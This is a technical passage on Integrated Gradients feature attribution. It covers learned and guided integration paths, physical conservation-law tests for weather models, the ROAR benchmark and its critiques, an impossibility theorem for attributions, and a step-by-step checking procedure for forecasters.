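Almost all of the improvement comes from the baseline. With the flow's baseline, the straight line does slightly better than the curve on both deletion tests and almost as well on insertion. This comparison is worth repeating for any method that changes both the baseline and the path, because without it we can't tell which change helped.

On the ideal path, the intermediate inputs are photographs mixed with noise, so they aren't realistic either. Zhang and colleagues say they neither assume nor prove that the path stays on the data manifold. They aim to choose the path by a stated principle that doesn't depend on the network being explained.

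The path depends on the trained flow. Zhang and colleagues trained the flow three times with different random starting values and explained the same predictions with each. The average rank correlation between the attributions was only 0.66. They then trained new flows on pairs of noise pictures and images produced by the first flows, which makes the paths straighter, and the correlation rose to 0.88. Two users with the same network and photograph but separately trained flows could still get noticeably different explanations.

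The paper also proves that the error in each attribution is at most Cε, where ε is the largest error in the flow's velocities. But C grows exponentially with L, a bound on how sharply the velocities vary from one point to the next. If L is 10, the factor e^L alone is about 22,000. For a realistic image model, the limit on the error may be far too loose to be useful.

### What the new paths give up

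A path that depends on the network being explained breaks Linearity. Kapishnikov and colleagues left open whether the guided path satisfies Linearity, but a small example shows that it does not. Let f = x₁x₂ + 2x₁ and g = 3x₂, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1).

- For f, the partial derivatives at the baseline are 2 and 0, so the guided path moves x₂ first. It has no effect while x₁ is zero, and the attributions are (3, 0).
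- For g, only x₂ matters, so the attributions are (0, 3).
- For f + g, the partial derivatives at the baseline are 2 and 3, so the path moves x₁ first. The attributions are (2, 4), although Linearity requires (3, 3).

Integrated Gradients gives (2.5, 0.5), (0, 3) and (2.5, 3.5), and the first two add up to the third. A failure of Linearity matters for forecasts that average several networks. A path from an autoencoder or a flow keeps Linearity if the same path is used for every network.

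A different weakness of generated paths is that a feature may overshoot its final value and come back, so the path isn't monotone. Suppose F = x₁x₂, with the same baseline and input, and x₂ first rises from 0 to 3, then x₁ rises from 0 to 1, and finally x₂ falls from 3 to 1. The attributions are 3 for x₁ and −2 for x₂. The negative attribution violates the axiom of non-decreasing positivity, because x₂ is higher in the input than in the baseline and raising it never lowers the output when x₁ is positive.

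Blurring can have the same effect. The bright eye of a black dog standing in snow gets darker at first as the blur mixes in the dog's fur, then brighter as it mixes in the snow.

| Path | What determines it | Linearity | Always monotone | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | The two endpoints | Kept | Yes | No |
| Guided | The network's gradients | Lost | Yes | No |
| Blurred | The input | Kept | No | No |
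| Geodesic Integrated Gradients | The network's derivatives | Lost | No | No |
| Manifold Integrated Gradients | An autoencoder | Kept | No | Yes |
| FRInGe | The network's predictions | Lost | No | No |
| Generative flow | A flow | Kept | No | Yes |

Paths from generative models also tend to lose Symmetry-Preservation, because two features that the network treats alike may change at different times along the path. Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that the guided path keeps this property. This doesn't contradict the uniqueness results for the straight line, which apply only when the same path is used for every function.

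Units also become important again, because the autoencoder method adds up squared changes over all features. If a weather map records pressure in pascals instead of hectopascals, the squared changes in pressure become 10,000 times as large, and the shortest path will mostly avoid changes in pressure. Standardising the features makes the result independent of the units, but it sets how much a change in pressure counts relative to a change in temperature.

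A learned path inherits the errors of its generative model. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the training data cover some cases poorly or contain misleading correlations, the attributions may reflect the flow's biases as well as the network's behaviour. Extreme weather is rare in any dataset, so a generative model is likely to be least reliable for forecasts of extreme weather, which are the ones people most want explained.

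### Physical systems with conservation laws

The four papers test their paths on photographs and retinal images, where nobody can write down a law that every valid input must satisfy. A physical system with a conserved quantity would allow a stricter test, because one could calculate how far each intermediate input violates the conservation law.

The test is informative only if the quantity is non-linear, because a straight line between two valid states already satisfies every linear law. Kinetic energy qualifies because it depends on the square of the wind speed. If the baseline is a wind of 10 m/s towards the east and the input is a wind of 10 m/s towards the west, both have 50 joules of kinetic energy per kilogram of air, but the midpoint of the straight path between them is calm air with no kinetic energy.

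A constant-energy path keeps the wind speed at 10 m/s and turns the wind through either north or south. Suppose the network outputs uv, where u is the eastward wind speed and v is the northward wind speed. This product measures how strongly the wind carries eastward momentum north.

| Path | Attribution of u | Attribution of v |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, through calm air | 0 | 0 |
| Turning through north | −157 | +157 |
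| Turning through south | +157 | −157 |

All three pairs add up to zero, the actual change in output. The two turning paths both obey the conservation law and are equally short, so neither criterion favors one over the other, but their attributions have opposite signs. Calm air also exists in nature, so the straight line is unphysical only for air that can't exchange energy with its surroundings.

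A simulation could provide a path on which every state obeys the equations, without any generative model. But the path may include detours that change the attributions. If the wind turned through an extra full circle along the way, the two attributions would change by another −314 and +314, or the reverse, and their total would stay the same.

A proper test could take much of its design from the Lorenz-63 study by Higgs and colleagues, which computes reference attributions from known equations. It would need a system that conserves energy, such as a frictionless pendulum or a simple fluid model without friction, because the Lorenz-63 equations include damping. The test would use the same baseline and input for every path, as in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, and record the energy at each intermediate input. It would then compute the attributions along each path twice, once with the network's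 derivatives and once with those of the equations. If the two agreed much better on the path with constant energy than on the straight line, unrealistic inputs would probably explain the poorer agreement on the straight line.

Even if the energy is exactly constant along the path, the agreement might be poor, because changing u while v stays fixed usually changes the energy. Training data that contain only one energy don't determine the partial derivatives, as with the dates on a circle.

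*Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a variant called tangentially aligned Integrated Gradients, which constructs a baseline, rather than changing the path, so that the attributions line up with the tangent space of the data manifold. This may reduce the influence of derivatives that point away from the data, but the user no longer chooses the baseline. A scientist who wants to know why 2022 was cooler than 2025 has already chosen 2025 as the baseline, and replacing it would change the question.

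## How can an attribution be checked?

Different baselines and paths give different attributions, so users would like a test that shows which one to trust. Sundararajan and colleagues knew of no such test in 2017. They illustrated the difficulty with a picture of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf. The attributions highlight parts of the leaf as well as the butterfly. They may be wrong, or the network may use the leaf to recognise the butterfly. Comparing the attributions with a hand-drawn box around the butterfly can't show which explanation is right. Removing the highlighted pixels can't either, because the altered picture is unfamiliar to the network.

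A test of an attribution would have to distinguish three possible faults: a bad attribution method, a bad model, and an unnatural test input, such as an altered picture. Researchers later tried to eliminate the third fault by training the network on the altered pictures.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, called their test ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has three steps:

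1. Train a network and compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The new network was trained on altered images, so they are familiar to it. If its accuracy falls sharply, the highly ranked pixels carry information about the class.

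Hooker and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs and from food and bird pictures. They trained five ResNet-50 networks for each setting. As controls, they ranked pixels at random and with an edge detector, two methods that don't use the network.

Removing a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs cut the original network's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%, but networks retrained on the altered photographs still reached 63.5%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like these.

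Integrated Gradients, with a black baseline and 25 steps, did worse than the random ranking on all three collections and at every level of removal, as did plain gradients and guided backpropagation. Two methods that combine gradients from several noisy copies of an image, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random.

Part of the poor result comes from how the ranking treated negative attributions. When Hooker and colleagues squared the attributions before ranking them, Integrated Gradients did slightly better than random. Squaring changes the order only by moving large negative attributions up the list. A pixel that counts against a class can be as informative as one that counts in its favour, but the original ranking removed it last. The 25 steps may also have been too few, since Swain and Singhi found large completeness gaps at 16 and 32 steps on another network.

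### Objections to retraining

*GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR scores retrained networks, so its results reveal more about the dataset's key features than about the model being explained. In the example of the two identical sensors, if a network outputs x₁, the correct attributions at (1, 1) are (1, 0). But after ROAR removes x₁, the new network learns to use x₂ and loses no accuracy, so the wrong attributions, (0, 1), would get the same score.

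Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that accuracy may not fall until a test has removed every copy of the same information, so they tested several levels of removal. Testing several levels can reveal that the information is duplicated, but not which copy the original network used. Images contain a lot of duplicated information. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy didn't drop until the test had removed 70% of the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest.

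The replacement value is another problem. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) cites several studies that object to filling every removed pixel with the same fixed value. A new network may recognise the class from the shape of the filled area, as when the missing pixels outline a bird. A 2022 variant called ROAD, for "remove and debias", tries to reduce this leak of information.

ROAR also favours smooth attribution maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half the pixels from bird photographs without using any attribution. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 28% when they formed a single random rectangle. A network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours more easily than it can infer a large missing region, such as a bird's head.

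Blurring the attribution maps before ranking the pixels improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Blurring doesn't use the network, so it can't add information about how the network works. Before blurring, the roughness of the maps alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

Song and colleagues also prove that a map can lose all its information about the network and still score better. In their example, two features are independent coin flips, and the first is also the correct label. If the network relies on the second feature, a faithful attribution ranks that feature first. A fixed rule that always ranks the first feature first ignores the network, but it gets a perfect score because removing that feature leaves nothing to predict the label from. ROAR can therefore penalise a correct explanation of a network that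 has learned the wrong thing, the kind developers most need to find.

The 2018 result is good evidence that Integrated Gradients with a black baseline does poorly at finding the pixels that a dataset's classes depend on, but it is weak evidence about whether the attributions describe the original network.

### Checking only the sum

Cui and Fan reject both removal tests and comparisons with human judgement. Comparing an attribution map with the outline of an object assumes that people look at the right features and that the network has learned to do the same. Removal tests ignore the way features work together. Cui and Fan give the example of a child's birth. The child would not exist without the father, so a removal test would give him all the credit, but it would also give the mother all the credit.

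Their alternative, attribution error, is the gap that the completeness check measures. They tested it on the object detector DETR, using 1,194 photographs and a black baseline. They used 256 steps, or 2,000 for photographs with large errors. The average error in the class probability was 0.27 for attributions to features from an early part of the network and 0.03 for features closer to the output. An error of 0.27 is large for a probability, so the check detected a numerical problem.

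But an attribution can have a small error and still be wrong, because the error is the same however a method divides the total among the inputs. For the product x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), with a baseline of zero, the attributions (6, 0), (3, 3) and (−100, 106) all sum to 6, so they all have an error of zero. Cui and Fan's conclusion that a sufficiently small error gives good reason to believe that a method works is therefore too strong.

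### The impossibility theorem

Another test of an attribution is whether it helps people answer a specific question about the network. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies questions about how the network behaves on inputs close to the original. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would help, and a hospital may want to know whether a network that reads X-rays responds to a watermark in the corner.

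The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear means that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. The theorem also requires models flexible enough to behave one way near the input and follow an almost arbitrary piecewise linear function elsewhere, which moderately large ReLU networks can do. The baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood being asked about.

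Suppose a user wants to decide between two answers, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". The user may apply any rule to the attributions. Let p be the lowest probability that the rule gives the first answer when it is correct, over all the models for which it is correct, and let q be the same for the second answer. The theorem proves that

p + q ≤ 1

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with p = q = ½. So without knowing more about the model, nobody can guarantee that using the attributions will work better than guessing.

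The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but have the same attributions. For a model with one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at F(x) − F(x′), so it depends only on the model's outputs at the input x and the baseline x′. Three piecewise linear models with baseline 0 and input 2 illustrate this.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1.5 | Output at 2 | Output at 2.5 | Attribution |
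|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |

As the feature increases near the input, the output of A rises and the output of B falls, but both have an attribution of 2. A and C are identical from 1.5 upwards, yet their attributions are 2 and 0. So raising a feature with a positive attribution may lower the output, and a network may use a feature whose attribution is zero. The same construction works with many features, because a flexible class of models includes some that depend on only one feature near the input and combine simple functions elsewhere.

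The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks than on these constructed models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output rose or fell and how much it varied. Integrated Gradients and SHAP predicted these changes little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did clearly better than guessing on images.

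These results are a serious warning about how people use attributions, but they don't show that the attributions are wrong. In model B, the output is 2 higher at the input than at the baseline, and the single feature is responsible for all of that difference. It would be a mistake to infer from this how the output would respond to a further small change in the feature. In the climate study, a positive attribution for the North Pacific explains part of the 1.3 °C rise since 1850–1880, but it doesn't mean that another degree of warming there would raise the network's output.

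Once the question is precise, simpler tools can often answer it. For a very small change, the plain gradient is reliable. For a larger one, a user can change the feature and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs are enough to detect whether the output responds to a feature. If L is a limit on how steeply the output can change, δ is the size of the change to the feature and ε is the smallest response of interest, then n random trials detect a response with a probability of at least

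1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a probability of 92%. A watermark of ten pixels that can all change at once needs about 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%, because the required number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. A tight value of L is also hard to find for a large network.

Grouping features may make attributions more accurate. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that if one group of features is correlated, attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions, while attributions to groups can succeed. Similarly, Krell and colleagues found that attributions to blocks of grid cells agreed better with the correct attributions than those to single cells did.

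### Gradients from a physical model

Removal tests suit weather data even less than they suit photographs. Higgs and colleagues point out that changing one variable while the others stay fixed usually breaks the physical balance between them, so they suggest changing physically related variables together. They also warn against requiring an explanation to stay the same after a small change to the input, because the atmosphere can respond strongly to small changes near a threshold.

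Weather researchers can check a neural network's attribution against an adjoint model, a check that image recognition lacks. Forecasters have long used adjoint models to trace a forecast quantity backwards through a physical weather model and calculate how it responds to every variable in the starting state. This calculation produces a gradient, the same quantity that a neural network's backward pass computes, so researchers can compare the two gradients directly, without removing inputs or retraining the network.

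Higgs and colleagues describe two such comparisons. Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025) studied Xynthia, a storm that struck western Europe in 2010. They calculated how the storm's kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay depended on the earlier state of the atmosphere, once with the adjoint of a physical model called COAMPS and once with a neural network called SFNO. In both calculations, the storm's growth depended mainly on the same narrow band of moist air. The maps for water vapour, temperature and north–south wind also had similar patterns, although the network's were smoother.

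Tian and colleagues (2026) found larger differences. They compared two machine-learning models with a conventional weather model, MPAS-A. One was GraphCast, a graph neural network, and the other was NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with learned components. GraphCast's gradients had three faults:

- They stayed large at the place where the researchers had changed the atmosphere, when the effect should have moved away.
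- They lacked the upstream pattern that physics predicts.
- They overestimated the effect of moisture about tenfold.

NeuralGCM's gradients were noisy from one height to the next. The software had computed all these gradients exactly, so the faults came from what the models had learned.

This comparison separates two of the three faults on the 2017 list. If an exactly computed gradient is physically implausible, the explanation is accurate and the fault is in the network. But a physical weather model also contains errors, so a disagreement doesn't always mean that the network is wrong. Xynthia is a single storm, and agreement there doesn't guarantee agreement for other weather.

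Both studies tested gradients, not Integrated Gradients, and compared the models at real atmospheric states rather than at intermediate inputs. Higgs and colleagues made this comparison along the whole line only for the Lorenz-63 system. Doing so for a real weather model would require running the adjoint at each intermediate input, and some of those inputs may be so far out of balance that the physical model's response is not meaningful either. A more practical check is to compare gradients at the two ends of the line, if both are real days. If the network's gradients are implausible even there, its attributions are unlikely to describe the physics.

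### A procedure for physical models

Several simple checks can each find a particular kind of fault in an attribution, but no single test can validate it. Suppose a network predicts 30 mm of rain for a town on Tuesday, and a forecaster wants to explain the prediction with Integrated Gradients.

1. State the question as a comparison between two states. "Why 30 mm on Tuesday and only 5 mm last Friday?" is suitable. "Would slightly drier air have reduced the rain?" is a question about small changes, so the forecaster should use the gradient or run the network again with drier air. This step can show that Integrated Gradients is the wrong tool. It can't show that the attributions will be accurate if it is the right one.

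2. Choose a realistic baseline that fits the question, preferably an observed state such as last Friday's weather. This avoids depending on the network's output for a state that can't occur. If the baseline is a long-term mean or a constructed state, compare it with observed days first. The intermediate inputs may still be unrealistic.

3. Report F(x′) next to F(x), along with the rain that actually fell on both days. If the network's outputs are 5 mm and 30 mm, the attributions have to explain 25 mm. If 12 mm fell on Friday and 30 mm on Tuesday, the true difference was 18 mm, and the attributions partly explain a forecast error. These numbers can also reveal that a supposedly average state doesn't produce an average forecast. They contain no information about how to divide the 25 mm among the features.

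4. Check completeness, then repeat the calculation with twice as many steps. A total of 19 mm instead of 25 mm means that there are too few steps or a mistake in the code. The second run can reveal errors that cancel in the total. Even a perfect result says nothing about whether the baseline is suitable, the intermediate inputs are possible or the network has learned the right physics.

5. Plot the output and the size of the gradient along the line, as Miglani and colleagues recommend. The plot shows where the forecast changes and where large gradients occur although it hardly changes. If the rain jumps from 8 mm to 26 mm between α = 0.4 and α = 0.5, the forecaster knows which states to inspect and where to add more steps. The plot can't show whether the jump is physically reasonable.

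6. Test the intermediate inputs against physical constraints, such as the limit on relative humidity, the balance between wind and pressure, or the conservation of energy. Suppose the air is far above 100% humidity between α = 0.4 and α = 0.5. By completeness, the attributions from that part of the line add up to 18 of the 25 mm, so most of the explanation depends on states that can't occur. The forecaster should also calculate the attributions for that part separately, because large positive and negative values may cancel in its total. This step finds only violations of the laws that someone thought to test. It also can't detect partial derivatives that point away from the data, as with the dates on a circle.

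7. Repeat the calculation with other defensible baselines, such as ten more days with similar large-scale weather and about 5 mm of forecast rain. They all fit the same question, so if moisture from the sea contributes between 12 and 15 mm with each of them, the choice of day matters little. If its contribution ranges from −5 to 20 mm, the forecaster should report that range and not just an average. A baseline that asks a different question, such as a day in January, doesn't belong in this comparison. Agreement is also not proof, because all the lines end at the same input and use the same network. To find out whether the result belongs to the weather or only to this network, the forecaster would need to repeat it with networks trained from other random starting values, or compare the gradients with those of a physical model.
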